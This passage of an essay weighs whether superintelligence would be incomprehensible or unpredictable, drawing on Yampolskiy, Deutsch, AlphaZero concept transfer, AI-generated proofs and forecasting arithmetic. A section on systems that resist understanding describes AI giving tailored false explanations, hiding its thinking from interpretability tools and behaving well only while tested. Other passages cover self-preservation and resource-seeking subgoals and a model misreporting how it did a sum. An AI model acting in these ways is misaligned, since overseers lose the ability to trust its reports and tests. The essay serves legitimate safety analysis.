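Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to show that some decisions of a superintelligence would have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. His example is a neural network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to approve or refuse a mortgage. If the bank gives the applicant all hundred facts and every weight in the network, it has provided a copy of the network without explaining the decision. If it names only the two most important facts, it leaves out 98 others that also contributed, and a decision based on those two alone might have been different.

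Yampolskiy generalizes this with a counting argument from data compression. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every N-digit string without losing information. He argues that if explaining a decision means compressing the calculation behind it, some decisions have no explanation shorter than the calculation.

The counting is correct, but the strings that can't be compressed are the ones without any pattern. A successful AI system makes good decisions because it has found patterns in its data, and patterns make a shorter description possible. Yampolskiy could still be right about subjects in which thousands of influences each matter a little, as may be true of house prices. But the counting argument doesn't show how common such subjects are.

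Yampolskiy's demand for complete accuracy is also far stricter than the ordinary standard. A completely accurate account of an eclipse would have to include every mountain on the Moon, yet astronomers understand eclipses. If the mortgage applicant has no income and the bank would have refused the loan whatever the other 99 facts were, "no income" is a good explanation of the refusal. Yampolskiy accepts that people fail his standard too, since they can't explain how they recognize a face and often invent reasons for their choices afterwards. He takes this as evidence that his result applies to every sufficiently complex intelligence. But then the result gives no reason to think that a superintelligence would be harder to understand than a person.

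He also argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it can never fully understand a mind with many more. An adding machine is a counterexample to this reasoning. A machine that adds two 50-digit numbers has 10^100 possible inputs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but a child who has learned to carry digits can understand how it adds them.

Yampolskiy's points about memory and attention are more convincing. He says an explanation ideally proves that the decision was correct, as when a chess computer justifies giving up its queen by showing a forced checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has three replies each time, the full proof contains 3^11, or 177,147, lines of play. Each line is easy to follow, but nobody could keep them all in mind. People hold about seven items in short-term memory, and Yampolskiy imagines a machine that holds a trillion.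 But he concedes that people and machines would belong to the same computational class if people had infinite time. So his argument supports only the claim that people could not understand a superintelligence in practice.

### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch defends nearly the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can come to understand anything that can be explained. According to Deutsch, no higher kind of understanding exists for a machine to reach. An advanced AI could think faster than people and remember more, but people can extend their own speed and memory with computers.

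A related argument starts from universal computation. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single simple machine can carry out any calculation that any other machine of its kind can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can do the same calculations by hand. So if a superintelligence is a computer program, a person with enough time could work through every step of its thinking.

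A language model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one word. A person doing them by hand at one per second, without breaks, would need about 6,300 years and still might not know why the model produced that word. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book but understands neither the questions nor the answers.

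A universal computer can't necessarily understand every explanation. The computers of the 1950s were universal in Turing's sense, apart from their limited memory, but they explained nothing. Deutsch therefore needs a separate reason to believe that people can understand everything explicable. The success of science is some evidence, since people have made sense of quantum mechanics with brains that evolved among hunter-gatherers. But the history of science includes only what people managed to understand, so any truths they couldn't understand would be missing from it.

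Deutsch offers a reason, missing from the animal comparison, why the step from mice to people might be special. Once a creature can represent any explanation in language and store what it can't remember, there may be no further threshold of that kind.

Deutsch and Yampolskiy disagree less in practice than their slogans suggest. Yampolskiy grants people the same powers as machines if they have infinite time, and Deutsch allows them as much outside help as they need. Both positions depend on unlimited time and memory. A theory that took 200 years to learn, even from the best possible teacher, would be comprehensible in Deutsch's sense, but no one with a normal lifespan would ever comprehend it.

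### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Computers have played chess better than any person for decades, so chess offers a way to test this question. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts in its network that it had acquired during training. This is evidence that a mind with a very different origin need not be completely alien to us. But a search for human concepts cannot reveal any concepts the program has that people lack.

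In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero does not share with human players. For each position on the board, every layer of AlphaZero's network produces a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. The researchers defined a concept as a direction in this space. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with several worse lines it had considered, and computed the simplest direction along which the preferred line scored higher at every move.

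They then kept only the concepts that contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and that another AI system could learn from examples.

Four leading grandmasters, including former and current world champions, tried to learn the concepts. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four of them, with four puzzles for each concept. They next saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and its main calculations, but without any explanation in words. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Converted from percentages into puzzles, the results were:

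| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) before the lesson and 24 of 52 (46 per cent) after it. The numbers are small, and no comparison group attempted both sets without the lesson, so the second set may have been easier. But the scoring may understate what the players learned, because a solution counted only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and the grandmasters often mentioned that move in their comments and then played another. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) say more cautiously that the results "suggest" an improvement.

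The ideas were easier to describe than to discover. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a sensible square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop to make the opponent push a pawn, then retreated to the same square. The pawn push exposed the opponent's king, so AlphaZero could soundly sacrifice its queen several moves later. The grandmaster understood this after reading the calculations, and solved two of the four new puzzles on that concept after solving none of the first four.

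Another concept, which involved valuing space and active pieces above recovering a lost pawn, did not transfer. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in the first round missed it in the last. Schut and colleagues think that human players have strong habits about what matters in a position, while AlphaZero has none and switches plans freely. They also point out that part of its strength is calculation, which nobody can teach.

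The study is good evidence against the claim that superhuman knowledge is always beyond people. It can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded the concepts that another AI failed to learn. The pupils were also among the best players in the world and still missed more than half of the final puzzles, so most people would presumably have learned much less.

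### Proofs that computers check before people understand them

AI systems now produce mathematical results that people have not yet understood, and in the last few months the difference between checking a result and understanding it has been unusually clear.

In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. People who understood the subject still had to check the answers, because correctness in such specialized work is hard to establish without expert review, as OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five of the attempts were probably correct, but that one OpenAI had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

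Six months later OpenAI removed much of this dependence on experts. It published ten results from an early version of its Astra model, each on a problem that had been open for at least a decade. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*, the 249-page manuscript came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but nobody has to follow the argument to know that the proof is valid.

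The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that outside customers would pay about $2,000 to find the ten solutions. At a page a day, a mathematician would need roughly a working year to understand the manuscript.

At least one of the ten is quite accessible to experts. In it, the model constructed the first known non-sofic group, an algebraic structure that cannot be approximated by finite ones. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later one, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". The article criticizes OpenAI's press release for ignoring this earlier work, and experts could make that criticism only because they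 understood the proof well enough to see where its ideas came from. Scientific American attributes the model's success to superhuman patience in fitting known pieces together rather than to a profound leap.

A result about the six-dimensional sphere has been harder to understand. In 1947, the mathematician Heinz Hopf asked which spheres have a "complex structure", roughly a consistent way of labelling their points with complex numbers. By 1951, mathematicians had ruled this out for every even dimension from four upwards except six. Kakaes, in *Transformation*, a Quanta Magazine column on mathematics and AI, describes how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in August 2026 that the six-dimensional sphere does have a complex structure. Alpöge used Claude to write his paper, which is nearly 100 pages long. It was so unclear that the Stanford mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid expected it to take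 a while to check.

Boris Alexeev of OpenAI then formally proved a version of the statement. Abouzaid told Kakaes that this was making mathematicians confident in the result, but that they had only just begun to digest Alpöge's proof. So people had good reason to believe the theorem before they understood why it was true.

Nothing so far suggests that this lack of understanding will be permanent. Another mathematician, Phillip Engel, has written a note that simplifies the argument, and says he did all the computations he needed to convince himself. He also remarked that if AI had not found the answer, people might all have died without knowing it. Mathematicians had searched for nearly eighty years for something that at least some of them could follow once they had it, so their failure to find it was not evidence of closure in McGinn's sense. Human understanding had not been a reliable check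 either, since an influential 1996 paper claimed that the structure was impossible, and mathematicians now think that paper was wrong.

People can also build on AI's discoveries. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, which the company shared in May, has already inspired further work. This is the company's own account, but mathematicians must understand at least part of a proof to extend it.

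Mathematics is probably one of the easier cases for human comprehension, because a proof consists of small steps that any trained reader can check, and mathematicians have long experience of turning ugly proofs into clear ones. A superintelligence's plan for running an economy would have neither advantage.

### Looking inside the system

People can study the model's proofs without knowing how it thinks. For each of its ten results, OpenAI also released the model's own account of how it found the solution. Such an account may be helpful even if it isn't accurate.

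Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a small example of the problem. It traces how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one, because it had learned how people describe addition separately from learning to add.

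The same study offers some hope that people can understand a system's inner workings, at least in part. The researchers found a method in the network that nobody had programmed, and it is perfectly understandable. But they reported that their technique gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even these accounts left out much of what happens in the network.

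### Whether the step follows from the first three

Today's models are already partly opaque, although none of them is a superintelligence. Engineers design a training procedure, which then sets billions of numbers that nobody chose. A much less capable network made in the same way would also be hard to interpret, so there is little reason to think that opacity always increases with intelligence.

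A superintelligence might be easier to understand than present models. Explaining things is an intellectual task, so such a system should be a better teacher than any person. It could notice which idea a pupil was missing and explain it in many different ways. The grandmasters had no such help, only moves and calculations. But the pupil's brain limits what even a perfect teacher can achieve, as the parody of the "teaching explosion" suggested.

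Developers could also insist on systems that people can follow. Yampolskiy objects that an AI restricted to decisions it can explain will sometimes pass over the best one. This is true if the best decision has no short explanation, but nobody knows how much worse the AI's decisions would be. Even a small difference might matter where companies or armies compete, because those that accepted unexplained decisions would have an advantage.

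The first three steps make one kind of incomprehensibility much more likely. Suppose that automated research ran ten times as fast as research does now, while people kept absorbing new results at today's pace. They would be nine years behind after one year and 45 years behind after five. Even if they could understand every individual result, they would understand a shrinking share of the whole. AI could write clearer summaries, but people would still have to read them at human speed. People would also lose knowledge of how the systems were designed. Engineers now at least know which design choices they made, but if AI systems designed their successors, people would have to learn about those choices from the AI systems.

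This kind of incomprehensibility comes from a lack of time, and it depends on the speed of progress. It could occur with AI no cleverer than a good human researcher, if there were enough copies. Unlike in the popular picture, people could choose what to study. A society 45 years behind in most fields might keep up in the few it considered most important.

### A system that does not want people to understand it

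So far the discussion has assumed that the system cooperates, or at least doesn't interfere. Yampolskiy points out that an advanced AI could give false explanations tailored to what a particular listener knows and is inclined to believe. Adults do a mild version of this when children ask where babies come from. A listener who couldn't have followed the true explanation would have trouble recognizing that the one they were given was false.

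How easily a superintelligence could deceive people depends on what they are trying to understand. A sound proof checker would reject a proof of a false theorem even if a hostile system wrote it, though the system might hide a misleading definition in the theorem's statement. It could deceive people much more easily about its reasons for acting, because no program can check a motive the way it can check a proof. Its inner workings fall in between. Researchers can examine the network without asking the system anything, but a capable enough system might learn to arrange its thinking so that their tools miss the important parts.

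The design of the chess study suggests one defence. Researchers can use the system's explanation to predict what it will do in new cases, then check whether it does. An explanation made up to suit a single decision would often fail this test. But a system that could tell when it was being tested might act in line with its false explanation until the testing was over.

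## Whether the future after superintelligence could be predicted

People can predict some things without understanding them, as sailors did with the tides long before Newton explained them. They can also understand something well and still be unable to predict it. Meteorologists know the physics of the weather, but they can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next month. So people might foresee some of what a superintelligence would do without understanding it, and the future might surprise them even if they did understand it.

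### Four kinds of prediction

"Prediction" covers several different achievements:

| Kind of prediction | In weather forecasting | For a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A single act or event | Rain at noon on 3 May next year | The next step in its plan |
| An outcome, by whatever route | A puddle will dry up in the sun | It will achieve its goal |
| A sensible probability | A 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow | A 30 per cent chance that it will resist being switched off |
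| The general course of events | July will be warmer than January | Machines will do most of the work |

Probabilities are sensible if they match how often things happen. When a good forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains on about 30 per cent of those days. A forecaster can meet this standard while being ignorant of a great deal. The physicist Michael Nielsen, quoted in Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), argued that predictions about a world dominated by AI might still rule out some possibilities even if they were much less reliable than today's.

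The strong Event Horizon claim is that nobody can predict anything about the world after a superhuman intelligence appears. That rules out all four kinds of prediction, but most arguments for the claim are only about predicting single acts.

### A horizon that moves

Vinge's image of an opaque wall suggests that nothing beyond it is visible, but he later gave a milder account. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) collected comments on the idea from thirteen people, along with Vinge's reply. Vinge explained that he had meant "singularity" as a metaphor from general relativity for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description, though nothing has to become infinite.

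On this reading, the horizon is a limit of a particular model, and another model may work beyond it. Newton's theory of gravity got Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, by 43 seconds of arc per century. Astronomers did not conclude that Mercury was unpredictable, and Einstein's theory later corrected the error. Vinge's defenders can reply that astronomers had decades to find the better theory, while Mercury kept moving as before. After a rapid takeoff, people might have to find new models while what they were modelling kept changing.

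In his replies, Vinge weakened his claim, saying only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He still leaned intuitively towards the stronger claim, but said he increasingly found a more level-headed view plausible. In *Singularity*, a contribution to the debate that followed, Hanson (1998) was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge still liked to use the word.

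The argument continued on a public mailing list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), where Michael Lorrey described the singularity as the horizon of a particular person's vision. In his view, people who enhance their intelligence can imagine more, so the horizon recedes and they never reach it. He thought internet civilization was already superhumanly incomprehensible to some people.

Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see only a horizon. But he expected the change to be as large as that from an embryo to a child, so that it would be strange to describe it as the same person moving along. His reply also leaves out people who stay unenhanced, for whom the horizon recedes only if their forecasting tools and advisers improve as fast as the world changes.

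### What the chess case needs

A weak chess player can predict that Deep Blue will win, but not which moves it will make. As the gap in strength grows, the result becomes easier to predict even though the moves become harder to predict. Ignoring draws, an observer who knows only that one player is rated 800 Elo points higher can be about 99 per cent sure that player will win.

Yampolskiy cites essays on this by Yudkowsky, who stresses that such unpredictability differs from randomness. Suppose the weak player assigns each legal move a probability of being Deep Blue's choice, and a random-number generator picks moves with those probabilities. The generator's moves would be as hard to guess as Deep Blue's, but the generator would lose.

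This kind of prediction works only if the observer knows the machine's goal. If Deep Blue's programmers had secretly set it to lose, an observer who bet on it to win would almost certainly be wrong, and its skill would make the error worse. The makers of a superintelligence might know its goal only in vague terms, such as Yampolskiy's example, "make the world better". Training might also have given it a different goal from the one they intended.

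The observer also needs to know the rules of the game. In chess, these are fixed, and nothing that happens off the board counts. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) says that a top chess program may make moves nobody could predict, but will generally do nothing except play chess. A general AI system can act in many fields, and in most of them nobody has a complete list of the possible actions. Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI safety that Yampolskiy quotes, describes agents that win by using options that people did not imagine and would not recognize in advance as likely to work. For example, a tenth-century general could have guessed that a twentieth-century army would beat his own, but not that it would come by air.

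Knowing the game and the players' goals is not enough to predict the winner if the players are evenly matched. An observer can't use ratings to pick a winner between two equally strong programs. If several superintelligences with different goals competed, people might be certain that one of them would get its way but have no idea which.

Predicting that a superintelligence will achieve its goal also leaves out most of what people care about. Yampolskiy points out that there are countless ways to reach any goal and that most of them have harmful side effects. A chess winner's choice of moves doesn't affect people outside the game, but a machine's method of producing cheap energy could harm people who live nearby.

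### What the impossibility proofs establish

Yampolskiy also offers a proof that a superintelligence is unpredictable. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the machine. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence.

The proof shows at most that no unaided person can predict every decision. People could still predict many of them, as anyone can predict a chess program's move when only one is legal. The proof also doesn't account for tools. A person of ordinary intelligence who had a copy of the system and its inputs could run the copy and read off the decision, though running the copy might be as dangerous as running the original. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still do better than chance.

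He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, simple programs in which each cell of a grid changes according to its neighbours. For some of these, the only way to find the exact pattern is to run the program step by step. Israeli and Goldenfeld showed that the large-scale behaviour of such a system can still be predicted without tracking the small details.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used a more rigorous argument, and a journal published a later version in 2021. They start from the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The argument then has four steps:

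1. Suppose someone has a checker that always correctly decides whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program, T, and write a new one that first runs T in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people only if T stops, because otherwise it never gets to the harmful part.
4. By checking the new program, the checker would therefore find out whether T stops. Since T could be any program, this would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

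This proof rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but it does not imply that any particular program is impossible to check. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that an algorithm can still solve the halting problem for some inputs. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops is easy to check.

People can sometimes settle individual cases of a problem that has no general solution, as an example from Alfonseca and colleagues shows. They discuss "busy beavers", very simple idealized computers that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. When they wrote, mathematicians did not know whether about 40 of the machines with five internal states ever stop. An online collaboration settled all the remaining five-state cases in 2024 and proved that every five-state machine that stops does so within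 47,176,870 steps. This is consistent with the halting problem being unsolvable in general, because the collaborators used different arguments for different machines. But working out whether some six-state machines stop involves unsolved problems in mathematics, so a much more complicated AI system could easily be too hard to analyse in practice.

A developer can refuse to run any program it can't verify, so it doesn't need a checker that works for every program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of behaviour. But they add that developers can build systems that provably meet it by combining operations they have already proved safe. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such restrictions would help with a superintelligence. They argue that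 it would need the state of the whole world as input to be useful for problems like epidemics and poverty, and that existing verification methods only work for much more limited programs.

Self-improvement makes verification harder still. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, concedes that one can in principle check a single fixed, finite system, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. But he argues that no algorithm can determine for every system whether it will still be safe after it next modifies itself. This applies to recursive self-improvement, but it is again a claim about all systems, so a company could still allow only modifications that come with a proof of safety and accept that it would miss many useful ones.

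Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to claim more broadly that no procedure can decide any interesting property of programs in general, including whether they are superintelligent. The physicist Matthew Fox (2024) disputes this in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finding that the theorem does not in general apply to traits such as being moral or contained. One reason for caution is that the theorem concerns only which outputs a program produces, while harm also depends on where they go. For example, a command to open a valve is harmless in a simulator but could be deadly in a chemical plant.

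These proofs concern certainty, which is their main limitation for forecasting. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that none will start a nuclear war. They say it is not obvious that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. That worry is reasonable, but it comes from how capable and unfamiliar the system would be, and it would be just as strong if the halting problem were solvable.

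### Physics, competition and common goals

Some predictions might hold for any superintelligence, whatever it was thinking. Fox recalls many mistaken claims about what no machine would ever do, such as invent logical proofs. He considers two such claims safe: no machine will break the laws of physics, and none will compute anything that an ordinary computer could not compute with unlimited time and memory. Under current physics, the second follows from the first, because such a computer could simulate any physical process. If he is right, even a superintelligence could not solve the halting problem, so it could not perfectly predict what every other program would do.

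Estimates of physical limits are only as reliable as people's knowledge of physics. In 1862, the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years, because no known source of energy could have lasted longer. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old and is powered by nuclear fusion, which he did not know about. Even a correct limit may be too loose to be useful. For example, knowing that nothing travels faster than light does little to help people predict who will govern them.

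Hanson bases his predictions on competition and scarcity. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) applies ordinary economics to a society of emulated brains that can be copied. If many owners compete and each can copy a worker for the price of some hardware, pay will fall towards the cost of running one more copy, whatever the workers are like. In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom similarly expected economic rationality to make some behaviour predictable if several independent agents compete.

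Bostrom suspected that there might be only one superintelligence. If it controlled everything, it would face no market and no rivals. Governments might also restrict copying, which would keep pay from falling. Vinge argued that economic arguments about what is worth doing depend on "who (or what)" receives the return. Economists could still predict that machines would prefer cheaper goods, but not which goods they would want.

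The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Bostrom both argued that certain subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. A system is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running, keeps its present goal and acquires more resources. The chess prediction depended on knowing the goal, but these subgoals would allow some predictions without it. In an example from Arbital, an engineer who saw superconducting cables in a huge alien machine could guess that they carried power efficiently, without any idea of what the power was for. Yampolskiy goes further and suggests that all of these subgoals reduce to becoming as intelligent as possible.

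How far this holds depends on the final goals that AI systems have. A system whose only goal is to finish a translation by five o'clock has little reason to make sure it is still running at six. Acquiring resources takes effort and may provoke resistance, so it isn't always worthwhile. A system trained on many tasks may not have one stable goal. Even a superintelligence that did seek resources could get them by trade or by force, and it might not seek the same ones that people do. Vinge imagined superintelligences that preferred the surface of a neutron star because data could travel faster there, though he added that less capable ones might stay on Earth.

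All of these predictions are coarse, but coarse predictions can be enough to survive on, as they are for rats that avoid traps. Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the 1998 discussion, made the same point about insects, some of which thrive around people. But insects got their reflexes through natural selection, over an enormous number of generations in which those with the wrong reflexes died. People might not have that long to learn from their mistakes.

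### Unforeseeable, but extinction or utopia

Some popular accounts hold both that nobody can foresee the world after superintelligence and that it will bring either extinction or utopia. Taken literally, these claims conflict, because "extinction or utopia" is a forecast about the general course of history. Someone who was 90 per cent sure of extinction, for example, could not also accept the strong Event Horizon claim. In *Technological Singularity*, a version of his symposium paper, Vinge (1993) describes the opaque wall but also discusses human extinction and, as the best case, immortality. He avoids contradiction by treating these as possibilities. In 1998 he added that his scenarios, taken together, were not consistent.

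Complete ignorance would not justify giving extinction and utopia equal chances, because the result depends on how many outcomes are listed. With only those two, an even split gives extinction a 50 per cent chance. Nielsen raised a third possibility, which Vinge found plausible, that people and superintelligences share the Earth much as people and bacteria do. Including it lowers the chance of extinction to 33 per cent, even though nobody has learned anything about AI.

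A forecast of extremes therefore needs its own argument. Bostrom gave one in the comment that Yampolskiy quotes. He expected superintelligences to have technology advanced enough to make the world conform to their values. The world would then probably settle into one of fairly few states, each containing as much as possible of something that the machines' creators had valued when they built them. Such a state might be wonderful for people or, if the creators had made a mistake, leave no room for them. Like the chess forecast, this one predicts the result without predicting the moves. It also requires similar assumptions, namely that one system dominates or several agree, and that their goal is stable. Futures between the two extremes become more likely if power is divided or the systems have limited goals.

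Vinge also compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger. He thought people could set the initial conditions to make events less hostile to them, though he admitted that the right nudge might not be clear. Trying to do this only makes sense if people can foresee some of the consequences of what they do now.

### How well people foresee ordinary technology

Forecasts of technology often fail even when no superintelligence is involved. In 1997, an astrophysicist told the New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players 19 years later. Good erred in the other direction when he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

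Experts have also disagreed about how close computers already were to the raw power of the human brain. Vinge describes an August 1992 workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, and another suspected they might be short by a factor of ten billion.

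Vinge predicted the kind of technology better than most people predicted the dates. In 1998 he named a sign that would show whether the singularity was coming. If programmers kept writing large systems line by line, he would bet that they would fail because of the complexity. If they turned to less predictable, biological methods, the most powerful systems in ten or fifteen years might be best described in biological terms. Fourteen years later, in 2012, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and developers now train their most capable systems instead of writing them by hand. The period Vinge forecast for the singularity itself, 2005 to 2030, has not yet ended.

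More recent forecasters have had much better data but still disagree by decades. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes the best human AI researchers during 2027. The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would take decades to transform the economy. In 2026, experts also disagreed about the present. Naam thought the self-improvement loop was much further from sustaining itself than Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply.

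Some of these forecasts can already be scored. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, the experts gave this an 8.6 per cent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. One miss doesn't show that their probabilities were bad, but the same group also underestimated progress on several other tests of AI.

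Forecasts over shorter periods may be more reliable. In October 2025, OpenAI set a deadline of September 2026 for its automated research intern, and it says it met it. But the company judged the result itself, so this is weak evidence of foresight.

The future can therefore be unpredictable without superintelligence, but faster progress would shorten the period that people can forecast. The Olympiad forecasters were looking three years ahead. If AI made research ten times as fast, a three-year forecast would have to cover as much technical change as a thirty-year forecast does now.

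## How likely the whole chain is, and who doubts which step

A chain of five steps can't be more likely than its least likely step, and it is usually much less likely. The chance of the whole chain is the chance of automation, times the chance of compounding if automation happens, times the chance of reach if both of those happen, and so on.

### Multiplying the steps

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose automation has a chance of 0.8 and the later steps, each given the ones before it, have chances of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. The chance of the whole chain is then

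0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10

Someone who thinks each step is at least as likely as not may still have to give the whole chain only a one in ten chance. The first three steps alone have a combined probability of 0.24.

Raising the chance of compounding from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the result from 0.10 to 0.18. Small errors in the same direction matter just as much. If every number is 0.1 higher, the result is 0.21, and if every one is 0.1 lower, it is 0.04. Nobody can estimate these chances to within 0.1, so the answer could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

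Now suppose that the same five numbers are the chances of each step considered on its own, without assuming the earlier ones. Multiplying them would be right only if the steps were independent, and they probably share causes. For instance, intelligence may be either easier or harder to improve than it looks. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and that the steps have these chances:

- 0.95, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 if it is easy
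- 0.65, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 if it is hard

Each step still has the same average probability as before. But the whole chain has a 49 per cent chance in the easy case and less than 1 per cent in the hard one, or 25 per cent overall. The result is higher because success at the early steps is evidence that improvement is easy. Once automation and compounding have happened, the chance of reach rises from 0.6 to about 0.81.

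A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. In the original example, there is a 0.4 chance that AI automates research but progress doesn't compound. If companies then had a 0.3 chance of reaching superintelligence anyway by buying more chips, the overall chance of reaching it would rise from 0.24 to 0.36. The chance of a superintelligence that is both incomprehensible and unpredictable would rise from 0.10 to 0.15, but the chance of getting there through all five steps would still be 0.10.

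### Whether long chains mislead

Yudkowsky calls one misuse of this arithmetic the "multiple stage fallacy". His example, which van Gelder (2016) discusses, is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast that Donald Trump had a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver reasoned that Trump had to get through six stages, with a 50 per cent chance at each. Yudkowsky objected that a candidate who had survived five stages might well have a much better than even chance at the sixth. Trump won the nomination, though this alone doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

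The problem gets worse with more stages, because people are reluctant to call any stage almost certain. A sceptic can therefore make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. For example, someone might give automation a probability of 0.8 as a single step, but when asked separately about coding, experiments and the choice of problems, they might give each 0.7, which multiplies to 0.34.

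But a detailed story can also seem more likely than it is. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* gives an example from Joe Biden's presidency. "Kamala Harris will become the next president" had to be at least as likely as "Biden will be removed from office and Harris will become president", because the second claim adds a condition to the first. Likewise, "AI will far exceed people by 2040" is at least as likely as "AI will take over AI research, set off a runaway and far exceed people by 2040". The longer claim may sound more convincing because it explains how AI would come to exceed people.

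Van Gelder describes a related error, failing to multiply the chances in a chain of independent events. A burglar with a 90 per cent chance of opening each of ten locks has only a 35 per cent chance of opening them all. Van Gelder thinks Yudkowsky's point may help explain why people get this wrong. In ordinary life, a burglar who has opened nine locks is probably good with locks, so the tenth seems almost certain.

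Both warnings are correct, but multiplying the probabilities is still valid if each is conditional on the earlier steps and the question is about that particular chain. Estimating them is difficult because it requires imagining a world in which the earlier steps have already happened. AI that had fully automated research would have learned to judge results that no computer can check, which would remove one of the main reasons to expect reach to fail. Conditioning can also lower the probability of a later step, because a machine that far exceeded people would probably be better at explaining itself.

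### Forecasts of automation

Most published forecasts are about automation or general AI ability. One of the boldest, which concerns only automation, comes from Anthropic's Jack Clark. The news site The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he put the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and about 60 per cent by the end of 2028.

Researchers disagree about whether AI already improves itself. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran online from 1 to 9 October 2026. About 26 per cent said that recursive self-improvement already existed, and 21 per cent expected it within two years. Another 35 per cent thought it would take between three and 25 years, and 3 per cent said it would never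 happen. The definition required AI to help create a better version of itself that could continue the process with little human intervention, and much of the disagreement may be about how much intervention counts as little.

Yang, a researcher quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), says today's systems don't qualify as self-improving AI because people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. Yang also says developers have to check the AI's work line by line because it too often invents something that doesn't work. Some researchers now skip that check, but people still decide what the AI should improve.

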